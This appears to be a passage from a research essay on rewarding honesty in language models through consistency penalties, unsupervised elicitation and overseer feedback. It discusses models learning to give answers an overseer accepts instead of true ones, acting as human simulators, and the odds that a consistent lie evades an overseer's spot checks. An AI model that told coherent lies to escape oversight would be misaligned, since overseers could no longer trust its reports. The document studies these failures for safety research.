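A penalty on contradictions rewards coherence, and a false story can be coherent. The simplest case is majority-vote training, in which a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. A model that answered "zero" to every maths problem would earn the maximum reward.

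*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model towards whichever answer it already finds most likely, whether or not it is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems. The model's answers converged much faster when the reward was based on majority votes than when it was based on the correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

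Such training can still work when the model starts with good knowledge of the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models improved in maths and science with rewards based on their own outputs, while Llama models, which had less specialised training, did not. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests checking whether the errors in the reward have a common component across a batch of questions. If wrong votes push the model in different directions, they may largely cancel out. The errors in a coherent false story don't cancel out this way, because they support each other.

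The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment was an early demonstration of the problem. In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review saying that someone called Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The consistency-based method then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In almost half of the runs, the method predicted her wrong answers about companies, though it was usually right about other topics. Farquhar and colleagues expect that extra consistency rules would not solve this, because a character's beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge. They add that the method may have been detecting something simpler than Alice's beliefs, such as whether two words in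 the prompt matched.

### A broader test of training without labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether other methods have the same weakness. Some methods searched the activations of Llama 3.1 models for consistent answers or for the direction of greatest variation. Another repeatedly gave the model its own labels as examples, which takes less compute than Internal Coherence Maximization and is about as accurate. The researchers also tried training on easy questions with known answers, and combining several methods.

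The first challenge was a feature more prominent to the model than truth. In one dataset, the model had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt included a professor's preference for one of them, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation changed it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two.

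The same thing happened with features that were already in the data. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched whether the comments were toxic at least as well as whether they were explicit.

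The second challenge was imbalance. An overseer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured the probability that a method would rate a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Only the method trained on easy labelled questions scored above 0.75. But imbalance didn't always do harm. On maths solutions, two of the methods did at least as well when trained on only wrong examples as on an even mix of right and wrong, but significantly worse when trained on only right ones.

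The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. The metric was the share of the total spread in confidence that came from the maths, where 50% would mean that both sets of scores were equally spread. Every method scored below 60%, even those that were good at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones.

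These results are evidence against using coherence alone, but none of them comes from a dense question graph. The methods that rely on explicit consistency mostly compare a claim with its negation, which links each claim to only one other. Canavan and colleagues did not test more complex consistency rules or models that deliberately interfere. They also warn that an overseer with no correct labels may not notice when such a method fails.

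### What can be proved about honest reports

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what feedback can achieve in principle. They define a truthful answer as a correct one and an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. So if the overseer can recognise correct answers, rewarding them also rewards honesty.

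The results are less encouraging when the overseer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that earns the most reward is then dishonest, because it gives the answers the overseer would accept. A relation with an exception could create this incentive. For example, the overseer's rule might be that a log differs from its backup only if someone edited it. If a model admits the difference but knows that a disk fault caused it, it would have to report a false edit to avoid the penalty.

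Friedl and colleagues also prove that perfect feedback in training isn't always enough. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies earn full reward until the system sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A human simulator would pass training in the same way.

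This impossibility theorem covers training that does not favour any system over others that perform equally well. It shows that such training can produce a dishonest system, but not how likely that is. It also assumes that every system makes the best use of its information, so it ignores any extra computation that lying might require. Training that favoured systems that are simpler or use less computation could still favour honest ones.

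### What could tip the balance towards honesty

Anchors have the strongest theoretical support, from the path and minimum-cut arguments, but no experiment has yet shown how many anchors it takes to make a trained model honest.

Known answers can also guide a search for coherent ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* includes a proof that such a search does well when the pretrained model already assigns the true answers high probability. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, and the model assigns each true answer a probability of 99.9% given the earlier ones. With 1,000 labelled examples, the theorem guarantees about 74% accuracy with 95% confidence. If the model assigns each true answer a probability of only 95%, the theorem gives no guarantee.

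Actual accuracy could be much higher, but the guarantee applies only on average, so any particular answer could still be wrong. It also requires the labelled questions to be a random sample, and an overseer may be able to label only the easy ones. The researchers also found in experiments that pushing too hard for coherence made the search settle on a narrow set of answers, so they kept the pressure moderate and stopped early.

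Canavan and colleagues provide some evidence on easy labels. They trained a simple classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to identify malicious commands. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model's. Combining many classifiers also helped in some cases. Some combinations produced labels that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning, which no other method did. But no method did well on all three challenges.

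The third possible advantage is that honesty may take less work than keeping up a false story. Nobody seems to have measured this difference in training, and in some settings honesty may take more work. UK AISI notes that obfuscated arguments can make honesty "intractably harder than deception" in some debate games.

The extra work matters only if it causes the model to make mistakes. Suppose the overseer checks 14% of relations, a lie has 20 neighbours, and the compensating lies cause no contradictions further away. A model that covers 80% of the neighbours on average has a 43% chance of being caught, so lying isn't worthwhile at the earlier values of P and g. If it covers 99%, the chance falls to about 3%, and lying becomes worthwhile again. Penalising contradictions could raise a model's coverage from 80% to 99%, unless it learns to be honest before it learns to lie consistently.
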